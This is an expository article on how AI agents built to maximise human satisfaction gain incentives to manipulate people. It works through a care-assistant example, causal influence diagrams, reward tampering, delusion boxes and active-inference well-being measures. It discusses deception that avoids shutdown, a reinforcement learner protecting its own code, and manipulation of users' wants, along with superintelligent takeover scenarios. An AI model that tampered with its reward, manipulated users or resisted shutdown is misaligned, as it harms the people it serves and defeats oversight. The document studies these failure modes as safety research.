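# Agents that optimise another agent's satisfaction, and their incentive to manipulate

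## What it means to optimise another's satisfaction, and where manipulation enters

An agent optimises another's satisfaction when its own goal includes how closely things match what someone else wants. The agent can be a person or a company, but most of the research concerns machines, such as care robots, assistants that infer what their users want, systems that recommend news and videos, and chatbots trained on users' ratings. Such a goal gives the agent a reason to help, but the agent can also achieve it in other ways, because people can become satisfied, or look satisfied, without getting anything they wanted. Economists have long studied goals that refer to other people's utility, and computer scientists have more recently found a way to identify where in such a goal an incentive to manipulate the person arises.

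Satisfaction depends on wants, and wants change, so any claim about satisfaction has to specify when the wants are held. A man might want a promotion in January but by June want only to be left in peace. If he is then left in peace without a promotion, his June wants are satisfied but his January wants are not. Satisfaction also differs from welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for them, because people can get exactly what they want and be no better off.

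### A utility term for someone else

The simplest way to write such a goal is U + aV, where U is whatever the agent values apart from the person, V is the person's utility (a number that is higher for outcomes the person prefers), and a is the weight the agent puts on V. At a = 0 the agent is indifferent to the person, and as a rises, the agent gives up more of U for the person's sake. U and V have no natural common unit, so a sets both the exchange rate between them and the agent's degree of concern for the person.

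*Be Considerate* (2021) adds a term to a learning agent's reward for the future return that others in its environment can expect, with two "caring coefficients" that weigh the agent's own reward against theirs. A later version of the design, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), offers several ways to handle uncertainty about what the others value. The agent can use the average over the possibilities or the worst case, or it can be penalised for leaving others worse off without being rewarded for leaving them better off. However, if the others' prospects are bad, the agent may score higher by never finishing its task, because finishing triggers the penalty.

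V can refer to another agent's experiences or to its preferences. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied whether language models act as if other models could be benefited or harmed. They distinguished regard for another's experiences from regard for its preferences, but could not tell the two apart in practice. A model that gives up computing time to another model that is stuck may be sparing it a bad experience, helping it towards its goal, or acting for an unrelated reason. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also appeared to show more regard for models of their own family than for others. An agent built to satisfy people uses the preference reading of V, under which it can gain by changing their preferences.

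A complication arises when the person has a term for the agent too. If Ann's utility includes Bob's whole utility and Bob's includes Ann's, then Ann's pleasure pleases Bob, which pleases Ann again, and so on without end. A forum post, *Taking into account another's preferences*, puts the problem as U = U₁ + aV and V = V₁ + bU, where U₁ and V₁ are what each of them wants leaving the other aside. Substitution gives

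U = (U₁ + aV₁) / (1 − ab).

As long as ab is below 1, the repeated effects of Ann's and Bob's satisfaction on each other shrink toward zero. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change which choices maximise it, so Ann can drop the denominator and act as if she cared only about Bob's self-regarding wants.

Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, solved the case in which each person splits a total weight of one between their own outcome and the other's whole value. Two people who split it evenly end up with two thirds on their own outcome and one third on the other's. The model breaks down with larger weights. For example, if each person adds twice the other's whole value to their own outcome, the only solution makes both worse off as their outcomes improve. The decision analysts Bell and Keeney had objected that valuing someone's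 whole utility counts the same pleasure twice. Simon and colleagues reply that one can avoid an infinite regress by solving both equations at once, as one does for an equilibrium in game theory. Solving the equations doesn't settle the moral question of whether Ann's dinner should count for more because Bob enjoys her enjoying it. For larger groups, Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, analysed when such mutual concern yields one definite utility for each person. Machines that serve people mostly avoid the regress, since few users care about the machine's score.

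### From the world to the estimate

An agent with a term for V cannot read V off directly. Several steps lie between the state of the world and the number that the agent actually maximises:

the world → the person's wants and beliefs → their satisfaction → the signal they give → the agent's estimate

For example, a patient in a care home cannot walk. The world includes the condition of her legs. She wishes to walk and has beliefs about her chances. Her satisfaction is how far the condition of her legs matches her wish. The signal is whatever she lets show, perhaps a smile, a complaint or a rating out of ten. The agent uses such signals to estimate her satisfaction, and its planning or training pushes that estimate up.

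The agent can act at any step. It can improve the world by helping her to walk, as its designers intended, or it can weaken her wish to walk. Weakening the wish leaves her body unchanged, but she is more satisfied when judged by the wants she now has.

It can also influence her beliefs. If she wrongly thinks her legs are recovering, she will smile and answer as if satisfied, although things are not as she wants them. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, worked out an incentive of this sort in a small game. An AI system is aligned with a human or not, with equal probability, and only the system observes which. It helps or does not help, and the human then shuts it down or leaves it on. The system gets 1 point for acting according to its type and loses 1 for acting against it. It gets 10 for staying on and loses 10 for a shutdown. If the human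 shuts down systems that don't help, an unaligned system gets 1 − 10 = −9 for not helping and −1 + 10 = 9 for helping. In equilibrium both types help and the human never shuts either down, so the human wrongly leaves the system on half the time. To decide whether this counts as deception, Ward and colleagues ask how the human would have acted on seeing the system's true type, so the test needs no access to anyone's thoughts. It also follows that nobody has an incentive to send signals about a fact the other party already observes, so it is hard to mislead a patient about her scans if she can read them herself.

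Further along the chain, the agent can influence the signal. It might ask for the rating just after the patient's grandchildren have visited, or plead for a nine. It can also corrupt the estimate, which need not involve the patient at all. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which an agent is supposed to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area, but tiles on the floor set how much reward each object earns. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by stepping on the tiles until rocks and diamonds both earn reward, and then collecting everything. The paper also repeats a hypothesis of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to draw more "likes". If the hypothesis is correct, systems already in use are tampering with their reward.

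### A care assistant with three options

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on which link of the chain the score comes from. The patient's satisfaction is 2 out of 10. The assistant can choose one of three actions, and its score is her satisfaction, however it is measured, minus a penalty for the action.

The assistant has three options. It can give her physiotherapy, which subtracts 3 from its score and has a 60% chance of getting her walking. Her satisfaction rises to 10 if she walks and stays at 2 if she doesn't, so her expected satisfaction is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and the assistant's expected score is 6.8 − 3 = 3.8. It can talk her out of wanting to walk, which subtracts 1 from its score and brings her satisfaction to 8. Or it can coax a rating of 9 out of her, which subtracts 0.5 from its score and leaves her true satisfaction at 2. We assume that she rates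 honestly unless the assistant coaxes her.

| Action | Score by her rating | Score by her final satisfaction | Score by her original wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy | 3.8 | 3.8 | **3.8** |
| Talking her out of it | 7 | **7** | 1 |
| Coaxing the rating | **8.5** | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each measure ranks a different action highest. An assistant that maximises ratings will coax the patient. If its designers give it a perfect measure of her true satisfaction, it will stop coaxing her and start talking her out of her wishes. Physiotherapy is the best choice only when the score is tied to the wants she had at the outset. By that score, the other two actions are worse than leaving her alone, which would earn 2.

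The obvious repairs to the middle column do little. Even if physiotherapy guaranteed a cure, it would score 10 − 3 = 7, which only ties with persuasion. More concern for the patient doesn't help either, because persuasion leads physiotherapy by 1.2a + 2, where a is the weight the assistant puts on her satisfaction, so a larger weight widens the lead. Making persuasion harder does help, and physiotherapy wins once persuasion takes more than 4.2 in effort. Physiotherapy also scores higher on average if persuasion works less than about 47% of the time and otherwise leaves her at 2.

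Tying the assistant to her original wants, as in the right-hand column, also has a drawback. If physiotherapy had less than a 37.5% chance of working, the assistant would do nothing. It would place no value on helping her come to terms with a wheelchair, which good nurses do.

### The incentive to influence

The agent has an incentive to influence the person when it can raise its score by changing something about them. To find such incentives, researchers draw causal influence diagrams. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the score it maximises and a circle for anything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides. For the care assistant that maximises final satisfaction, one route runs from its action to the score through the patient's legs, and another runs through her wants.

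Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned the picture into a definition. Let D be the decision, X some variable and 𝒰 the total score. Write X_d for the value that X would have taken if the agent had done d, and 𝒰 with the subscript X_d for the score when X takes that value while everything else goes on as before. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy π* and given what the agent observes (pa),

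E_π*[𝒰_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[𝒰 | pa]

for some decision d. In words: if the agent could choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects, would that choice make a difference to the score?

By this test, the care assistant has an incentive to influence the patient's wants. When it is scored on her final satisfaction, its best action is to talk her out of walking, for a score of 7. If we keep that action and her unimproved legs, but set her wants to what they would have been under physiotherapy, she still wishes to walk and cannot. Her satisfaction is then 2 and the score, after the deduction for the action, is 1. This change in the score shows the incentive. When the score uses her original wants instead, the best action is physiotherapy, at 3.8. Swapping in the wants she would have had after a persuasive talk changes nothing, because the score doesn't depend on them. The assistant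 therefore has no incentive to change her wants, though it still has one to improve her legs, as it should.

Everitt and colleagues also proved that a design can be shown to have no instrumental control incentive without doing this arithmetic. A diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to the score. Their example is a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the path exists. Posts that stir up strong emotion may earn more reward, because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. Their remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's *original* opinions. This removes the path through the influenced opinions, while the system still has a reason to serve posts the user would like. It works only if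 the model accurately predicts what the original user would click. If its training data include users whom earlier posts had already changed, its predictions will reflect that influence.

The method has spread well beyond recommendations. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only where the same kind of path runs through that outcome. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the diagrams to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. But a diagram contains only the structure of a problem and no numbers, so it cannot show whether the incentive to influence the patient's wants is stronger than the incentive to influence her legs. It also cannot establish that an incentive exists in a particular case. As Everitt and colleagues point out in the paper on reward tampering, an arrow means that one thing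 *can* depend on another, so a diagram can only rule incentives out. The conclusions also depend on drawing the right arrows, which is hard with people because it is not obvious even to a patient where her beliefs about walking end and her wish to walk begins.

### From incentive to behaviour

An agent has an incentive to manipulate whenever manipulation would raise its score. It acts on that incentive only if it can find the action that exploits it and something selects that action, either a planner that searches ahead or a training process that reinforces actions that scored well. A care assistant that has no model of how wishes form and has never happened to try persuasion will go on giving physiotherapy, even if persuasion would score much higher. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual reasons why a system doesn't act on an incentive: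 too little data, too little training, too little capacity, or training that has settled on a policy which no small change improves. All of these are limits on competence, so they offer less protection as systems improve. Experimenters have tested how far trained systems, particularly chatbots, act on this incentive.

Besides competence, the agent's power over the person and its optimisation horizon also matter. A system whose output barely affects people gains little from trying to change them, and the 47% threshold in the example is one case of this. The optimisation horizon is how far ahead the agent counts the effects of its actions. Carroll and colleagues observe that no recommender can make a user addicted in one step, but one that plans over many steps could attempt it gradually. Shortening the horizon might therefore guard against gradual manipulation, but it would backfire for the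 care assistant, at least with respect to ratings, because physiotherapy takes weeks to help, while coaxing the person into giving a nine works immediately.

An agent can also influence people without having an incentive to do so. A language model may pick up manipulative habits from the human writing it learns to imitate, whatever it is later rewarded for. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, warn that an agent with no incentive to change someone's beliefs may still shift them systematically as a side effect. They call a part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, and their leading examples are people's preferences and political beliefs. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate thing can also withstand accidental disturbance, as a puzzle box can be taken apart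 by pressing in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly sturdy in this sense, but this is a guess, and they acknowledge that proving a system stable in this way is an open problem.

As a working definition, manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, wants or feelings that bypasses or exploits their judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact account, including whether it has to be hidden or harmful. By this definition, talking the patient out of walking may or may not be manipulation. The assistant might explain that four patients in ten get nothing from the exercises, describe life in a good wheelchair, and let her think it over. Or it might frighten her with stories of falls every evening when she is tired. If both approaches leave her satisfaction at 8 and both cost 1, both score 7, and a goal defined over her final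 satisfaction gives the assistant no reason to prefer the honest conversation.

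## Machines designed to make people happy or relieve their distress

In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that very capable machines should have human happiness as their basic value. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use this learned recognition to reward more powerful machines when people are happy and penalise them when people are unhappy. The powerful machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and choose their actions based on those predictions. Hibbard thought that a machine with these values would love all humans unconditionally. A care assistant of this kind would judge a patient who cannot walk by her smile and tone of voice, so its reward would depend only indirectly on the condition of her legs.

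Researchers still propose versions of this idea. In 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward), proposed agents that learn mostly from measurable signals in the world. Users' reports of how satisfied they are would adjust which signals count as reward, so a small amount of human feedback would steer a great deal of learning. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan won't work. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) restates part of the argument: if people's signals of happiness and distress feed into the reward, the agent can score higher by forcing people to give better signals, or by modifying them so that they do.

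### Tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to Hibbard's proposal in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He worried that a machine could learn the wrong thing from good examples, and told a possibly apocryphal story about an army's neural network for spotting camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without from sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, every smiling person in Hibbard's training data is an example of both a happy human and a certain arrangement of curves. As long as the machine meets only ordinary faces, it will behave the same way whichever of the two it has learned to value. But a very powerful machine can make new objects, and a microscopic picture of a smile takes far less matter than a happy person. Yudkowsky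 asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

Hibbard replied that this assumed an absurdly poor version of his design. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligent machine, they will also be able to build a recogniser that reads human expressions better than people do, and no person mistakes a molecular picture for a happy human being. Yudkowsky answered that a machine can know the difference and still make the pictures if its reward comes from something that scores them highly. Greater intelligence improves the machine's predictions and plans, but it doesn't change the reward, which Hibbard's design fixed beforehand.

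Hibbard was right that the example is crude. His machines would attend to voices and bodies as well as faces, and recognition has improved enormously since 2001. But a recogniser can correctly identify every everyday face and still give its highest score to something that is not a face. Byrnes compares the likely result of maximising a learned reward function to DeepDream images, the hallucinatory patterns that appear when a program adjusts a picture to activate an image classifier as strongly as possible. The classifier can recognise dogs in photographs quite well, but a search for whatever scores highest goes far outside the examples on which anyone checked it.

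### The delusion box

Unlike Yudkowsky's machine, a machine that can tamper with its own sensors does not have to make the faces. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) imagines an ideal agent with a "delusion box". The box applies a rule f to each observation o from the world, and the agent receives only f(o). The agent chooses f, so it can leave observations unchanged or make the box return the same favourable observation whatever happens outside.

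Ring and Orseau considered what four kinds of agent would do with the box:

- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it sets the box to show the maximum reward.
- A goal-seeking agent scores when its observations show that it has reached its goal, so it sets the box to show the goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores by predicting what it will observe next, and a box that always returns the same thing makes this trivial.
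- A knowledge-seeking agent scores by ruling out hypotheses about its environment. It has a reason to leave the box alone, because observations that it has written itself teach it nothing.

These are mathematical ideals with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau reached their conclusions by argument, without running the agents. They also considered the case where the world can overwrite the agent's program. Once the box guarantees it the highest possible reward, the reinforcement-learning agent acts only to keep its code from being altered, so it behaves like an agent whose sole task is to survive.

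Hibbard's machine is a reinforcement-learning agent. With a delusion box, it could show itself footage of laughing crowds for as long as it kept running. Even a perfect happiness recogniser would not prevent this, because the people in the footage do look happy. The patient in the care home would get no physiotherapy, and if she or the staff tried to switch the machine off, it would have an incentive to stop them.

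### Hibbard's redesign

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) addresses this problem. An ordinary agent of this sort computes its utility directly from its history of actions and observations. Hibbard proposed that the agent first infer a model of the world from its history, then compute utility from the things in the model. The care assistant would score the patient's mood and legs as its model represents them, and would use the camera image only as evidence about them. It would then rate tampering with the camera as a bad plan, because its model predicts that she would still be lying in bed while the camera showed a false picture. The assistant would also have lost the observations it needs to help her.

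Hibbard acknowledges a drawback of this design. The agent has to learn the model, so its designers don't know the model's internal structure in advance. They have to describe "the patient" well enough for the machine to find her in whatever model it learns, which requires some assumptions about the world. Hibbard thought these assumptions reasonable for machines that humans design to act in the physical world.

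In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) he also specified whose values should count. The machine first learns a model of the world, including its people, and only then acts. It scores a possible future by using the model to work out how present humans would value it. Changing what people want next year would not improve the score, because the score depends on what people value now. The purpose of this rule is clearest in the case of wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* points out that a person who objects to wireheading might, after someone forces it on them, have an even stronger preference for it to continue. If those later preferences counted, they would justify having forced it on the person.

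Of Hibbard's two changes, scoring the modelled world removes the reason to corrupt the estimate, and asking present humans removes the reason to change people's wants. The second change has the same drawback as scoring the care assistant by the patient's original wants. A person is sometimes better off if their wants change, as when the patient would do better to come to terms with using a wheelchair. The redesigned machine must also still learn from data what present humans value, as the earlier machine learned to recognise happiness, and a powerful search for the best-scoring future could exploit mistakes in what it learned too.

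### Well-being as fit with a person's own model

A different approach starts from a mathematical definition of well-being. It comes from active inference, a theory of the mind that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. According to the theory, a brain contains a probabilistic model of what it will sense and why. People perceive by fitting the model to their senses, and act to make their senses fit the model. Someone whose model says that she is warm will put on a coat when she feels cold. Expectations therefore double as preferences. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, a paper that Friston co-wrote, use the theory to describe an "empathetic agent", which infers other people's models of the world and from them how well those people are doing. They define a person's well-being at time t as

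well-being(t) = log P(d) = −harm(t),

where d is the data the person has at that time and P(d) is the probability that the person's own model gives to it. Statisticians call log P(d) the log evidence for the model. It is low when things are happening that the model makes unlikely.

Suppose the patient thinks it 80% likely that her legs are recovering. She expects one week in ten to be bad if they are, and nine in ten if they are not. Then she has a bad week. Her model gave this a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so her well-being, measured as log evidence, is ln 0.26, or about −1.35. As Da Costa and colleagues explain, log evidence equals accuracy minus complexity. Accuracy measures how well her updated beliefs explain what happened, and complexity measures how far those beliefs moved from the ones she started with. The bad week lowers her confidence in recovery from 80% to 31%.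 Accuracy is then −0.78 and complexity is 0.57, so log evidence is −0.78 − 0.57 = −1.35.

The paper does not draw the consequence for manipulation, but it takes only one further step. Write P_θ for the person's model, with θ standing for everything that could be different about it. If an agent changes her data from d to d′ and her model from θ to θ′, her well-being changes by

log P_θ′(d′) − log P_θ(d) = [log P_θ(d′) − log P_θ(d)] + [log P_θ′(d′) − log P_θ(d′)].

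The left-hand bracket is how much her situation improves, as judged by her original model. The right-hand bracket is what the agent gains by changing her model. An agent that maximises only the total has no reason to prefer one source of gain to the other.

Treating the patient and lowering her expectations can produce exactly the same score. If treatment gives her a good week, which her model thought 74% likely, her well-being is ln 0.74, or −0.30. If the week is still bad, but the assistant has convinced her beforehand that she has only a 20% chance of recovering, the probability of a bad week is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, and her well-being is again −0.30. The score is the same whether or not the prognosis is true. If the assistant gives her both the prognosis and the treatment, she doesn't expect the good week and her well-being is back at −1.35, so an unexpected recovery counts as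 a harm. A defender of active inference could reply that a model encodes what a person prefers, so someone who confidently expects bad weeks must in some sense prefer them, but that would mean the assistant had changed her preferences by talking to her.

Critics of active inference have long asked why, if people avoid surprise, they don't shut themselves in dark, silent rooms. The usual answer is that people don't expect to live in such rooms, so being in one would be very surprising. This is a good answer for a person acting alone, whose model has been shaped by a normal life, but it is weaker when a capable assistant also influences the model, because the assistant could gradually get the person used to the room.

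### An objective for reducing harm

Da Costa and colleagues turn their definition into a goal by sketching a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Their agent chooses actions to minimise

G = D_KL[P(FE | a, d) ‖ P(FE | d)] + E[−log P(o | FE, d)].

FE is the other person's harm, a is the agent's course of action, o is what the agent will observe, and d is now the agent's own data. The first term is the risk. D_KL measures how far the probability distribution of harm the agent predicts is from the one it would prefer, and the designers can make it prefer low harm. The second term is the ambiguity, which is high when the agent would learn little from its observations about how the person is. A new assistant would therefore have a reason to ask the patient questions before it did much else.

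One preference that the paper suggests gives each level of harm a probability that falls off exponentially. If λ is the rate at which it falls, the risk works out as

λ × (expected harm) − (entropy of the predicted harm) − ln λ,

where entropy measures how spread out the prediction is. The agent therefore aims at a spread of mostly low values and doesn't push harm down at any price, which makes it more moderate than Hibbard's machine. But harm enters the formula only as a number, so lowering the patient's expectations still counts for as much as treating her legs. The ambiguity term doesn't prevent this either. The agent can reduce ambiguity by asking her how she feels, and it could also do so by keeping her in states that are easy to read, such as deep sedation.

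Da Costa and colleagues concede that empathy alone guarantees nothing, since a competitor can use a good model of someone to deceive them, and that even benevolent agents may deceive people when it improves their well-being, as with white lies. The patient's bad week shows how a lie could score well. Suppose the assistant falsely tells her that seven weeks in ten are bad even for people who are recovering. She still thinks she has an 80% chance of recovery, and her model now gives the bad week a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74, so the lie scores exactly as well as the treatment did.

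Asimov's Second Law requires robots to obey humans, and Da Costa and colleagues suggest that their agent would learn to obey without a separate rule, because disobedience causes harm as they define it. But they add that the agent would do what makes people better off even without their knowledge or against their explicit orders. They therefore think that such agents should perhaps have limited powers until the agents understand well enough what benefits people. The agent also bases its inferences on the person's model, so it looks only as far ahead as it infers that she does, and may fail to protect her from something she cannot foresee but would certainly mind when it happened. The proposal is still theoretical, and they say that nobody has yet built agents that can learn the structure of other people's models in the way it requires.

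### Sympathy as a reward

Byrnes starts with the brain and asks what a machine would do if it had something like human compassion. In *Social drives 1* (2025) he proposes that part of the brain's reward system responds to other people's feelings. He calls one part of this response Sympathy Reward. It gives a person pleasure when friends and people they admire seem to feel pleasure, and displeasure when those people seem to suffer. Even the thought of a friend in pain is unpleasant. The brain circuit he describes is a hypothesis, and he doubts that psychological experiments could do much to confirm it.

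Much of what Sympathy Reward does is good, because it makes people want to relieve suffering. But it responds to how people feel, regardless of whether they consent to the means. Byrnes thinks it therefore gives us some motivation to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes, or to step in when someone is struggling even though they find meaning in the struggle. He also cites lobotomies as a historical example. In people, other motives usually outweigh this motivation.

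A machine might not have the other motives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers a superintelligent machine that has Sympathy Reward and nothing to balance it. He expects it to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or perhaps to kill everyone and fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Unlike the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario, this one is not mistaken about what happiness is, since heroin does produce pleasure. But because it responds only to pleasure, it has no reason to care that people wanted to go on living their lives.

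This prediction depends on how strong and how isolated the drive is. A weak version in a machine with little power would do little damage. Byrnes is describing a machine that can overpower humanity, and he assumes that any goal about the state of the world gives such a machine a reason to do so. People who reject this assumption can still accept his smaller claim, that a drive to see others feel better does not by itself include respect for what they want.

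### Looking away

*Social drives 1* also describes how the same drive can make people ignore suffering. Someone who finds it unpleasant to see a friend suffer can either help the friend or look away. Byrnes writes that people can also switch the feeling off by not thinking about the sufferer, or by thinking about them without really seeing them as a person, for example by attending to a deformity instead of the face. They can come to see the sufferer as unimportant, or as an enemy whose pain is welcome. They can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine. These may begin as innocent mistakes, but people have a motive to make them because each brings relief.

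The care assistant can lower the distress it registers by treating the patient or by spending less time in her room. The second option is a way of looking away, which in the terms of the first section is an action on the estimate, like the delusion box. An engineer creates this option by wiring a robot to feel bad in the presence of suffering, and a hospital creates it by basing pay on the number of complaints on file.

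People don't always look away from others' suffering, and Byrnes thinks this needs more explaining than the fact that they sometimes do. He suggests that they keep looking because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, because anxiety involuntarily returns their attention to a problem, and because they love or are interested in other people. A designer who copied only the unpleasantness of seeing others suffer would leave out these other reasons to keep looking.

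### How the person can exploit the agent

The person can also manipulate the agent. Byrnes observes that if one person cares about another's well-being, the second person can influence the first by feeling an emotion or convincingly pretending to feel it.

An assistant might divide ten hours between two patients in proportion to the distress each of them shows. The first patient's distress is 6 and the second's is 4, so she gets six hours and he gets four. If he acts as if his distress were 9, he gets six hours and she gets four. If she then acts as if hers were 9 too, they get five hours each, both have to keep exaggerating, and the assistant can no longer tell who needs more help. It could discount every complaint by a third, but a newcomer who reports honestly would then get too little. The more weight the assistant puts on distress, compared with everything else it values, the more a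 patient gains by exaggerating convincingly.

A device that measured distress directly would stop people from faking it, just as nobody in Ward and colleagues' game signals a fact that the other side can already see. Some incentive would remain because, as Byrnes notes, people also have a strategic reason to make themselves really feel the emotions that bring help. A patient who gets company whenever she despairs and is left alone whenever she copes has a reason not to cope. The assistant may then cause more despair than it relieves, although neither of them intends it.

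Strong sympathy with whoever is visibly suffering can also lead the agent to help that person in ways that harm someone it isn't attending to, or to make a person feel better now but leave them worse off later. Byrnes thinks this is the main truth in *Against Empathy* (2016), in which the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy is a poor guide to doing good.

### Caring about someone and maximising an estimate

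All these designs represent someone's happiness as a number, and it may be a mistake to treat caring about a person as trying to make such a number large. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued along these lines in a series of posts in 2022, including *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* and *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. He imagines a mother whose child misbehaves at school. She might raise a child who cares about working hard and behaving well, or one who cares about how highly his mental model of her would rate his plans. The two may act alike while they are young, but as they grow cleverer, the second child has a reason to look for plans that his model of her would rate highly by mistake, such as plans with a bad feature that she wouldn't notice. The first child has no reason to look for such plans, because they wouldn't help him work hard.

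Part of the difference can be written down. Let Ŝ be the agent's way of estimating the person's satisfaction. After an action a, the agent will make observations o_a, and the world will be in a state w_a. An agent that wants a high reading in future chooses a to maximise the expected value of

Ŝ_later(o_a),

while an agent that uses its present judgement to assess the world it would bring about maximises the expected value of

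Ŝ_now(w_a).

A delusion box raises the upper quantity without raising the lower one. So does leaving the patient's room or rewriting the software that does the estimating. Hibbard's first change relied on the distinction between these two quantities.

Turner's criticism goes further, because even the lower quantity is a rating of plans, and an agent that searches for the highest-rated plan will tend to find one whose rating is too high. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose the care assistant considers a hundred equally good plans, and its estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The best-looking plan will appear about 2.5 points better than it is, or about 3.9 points better if there are ten thousand plans. The error is therefore small for an agent that chooses among a handful of sensible treatments, but large for one that searches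 through every possible treatment, and that agent may choose something bizarre.

Turner concludes that an agent should not aim at high ratings. He thinks people's values shape which plans come to mind, and someone who cares about a patient does not look for treatments that would fool their own judgement. If they learn that a plan appeals to them only because of a flaw in their judgement, they drop it. On this view, an agent's values don't have to be right about every conceivable plan, because the agent has no reason to seek out the plans they are wrong about.

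Turner's distinction between making mistakes and having a motive to seek them out is real, and only the second problem gets worse in a directed way as an agent grows more capable. The distinction has a limited scope, though, because any agent that plans has to compare its plans, and the comparison can be wrong. A caring agent that considers enough options will run into the optimiser's curse even if it isn't looking for errors. The posts also give no method for raising a child who lacks the motive to seek out errors. The mother in the example simply succeeds, but an engineer who can reward only what she sees may, like many parents, instil that motive while believing she has avoided it.

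Even an agent that sincerely wants the patient to end up satisfied, and has no interest in its own estimates, may talk her out of wanting to walk. What the agent cares about therefore matters as much as how it cares. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), Kaj Sotala suggests that people have an innate motivation to fulfil the preferences of those they care about. He thinks that we constantly simulate what others would want and how they would react, in order to get along with them, and that caring about them also makes us value the outcomes they would prefer in the simulation. If we simulate a patient who wants to walk and hates being handled, the simulated patient will object to a campaign to change her mind as well as to staying in bed. Sotala concludes hopefully that an AI system will already have most of what it needs to be kind, because it needs good simulations of people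 to follow their instructions.

There are several reasons to doubt this. A con artist also simulates what his victims want, and as Da Costa and colleagues say of their own agents, a good model of someone is as useful for deceiving them as for helping them. The extra component separates helping from deceiving, and Sotala's argument that it is easy to get rests mostly on the observation that people often enjoy pleasing even strangers. Training on people's approval might also produce an agent that pursues approval instead of their preferences, because approval is a simpler target. And the familiar examples of caring, such as people and dogs, have little power over those they care about, so flaws in how they care do limited damage. These examples don't show what the same kind of caring would do in a machine that could reorganise its owner's life.

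*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* offers a possible explanation of how caring about others survives when it brings no outward reward. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button that would vaporise a planet of happy aliens, far beyond anything he could ever observe, and get his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would ever know. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. An agent whose reward depended only on outward events would gradually learn that secret harm doesn't reduce its reward. Byrnes suggests that in humans a learned detector of other people triggers compassion, and that this detector updates only while real people are there to be seen and heard. It still works when they are absent, but because it isn't updating, a person doesn't gradually learn to stop caring about those who are out of sight. If he is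 right, a designer could protect a machine's concern for people by controlling when it learns. However, this explains only why compassion persists, and a machine with lasting compassion could still aim at bliss.

### Why loving parents do not drug their children

Parents provide a test for these ideas. Most want their children to be happy and have great power over them, and small children can do little to resist. The test is whether parents would give a child a harmless, free drug that made the child blissful for life. The drug has to be imaginary because the dangers of real drugs are reason enough to refuse them. A parent who was maximising an estimate of the child's happiness would accept it, but it seems likely that most parents would refuse.

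Turner and Sotala's explanation is that parents care about the child and the life it will lead, not only about how it feels. *what can we learn from parent child alignment for ai*, an essay by a father of three sons, fits this account. He describes trying to help his sons find their own way and reach their own goals, which a life of drugged contentment would prevent. But he also says that parental love can fail, since many parents neglect their children. And an infant has hardly any goals of its own, so a parent who tries to respect them must partly guess at the person the child will become.

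Byrnes gives a different answer when he discusses the antidepressant in the drink. In *Social drives 1*, he writes that Sympathy Reward does push people to do such things, but another drive usually outweighs it. He calls this drive Approval Reward, the pleasure of having others think well of us, which over time becomes pride in living up to the standards of people we admire. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he uses it to explain why normal people look for another way to help when they find that someone hates the way they are being helped. On this account, parents do feel some pull towards giving the drug, but they would be ashamed to do it.

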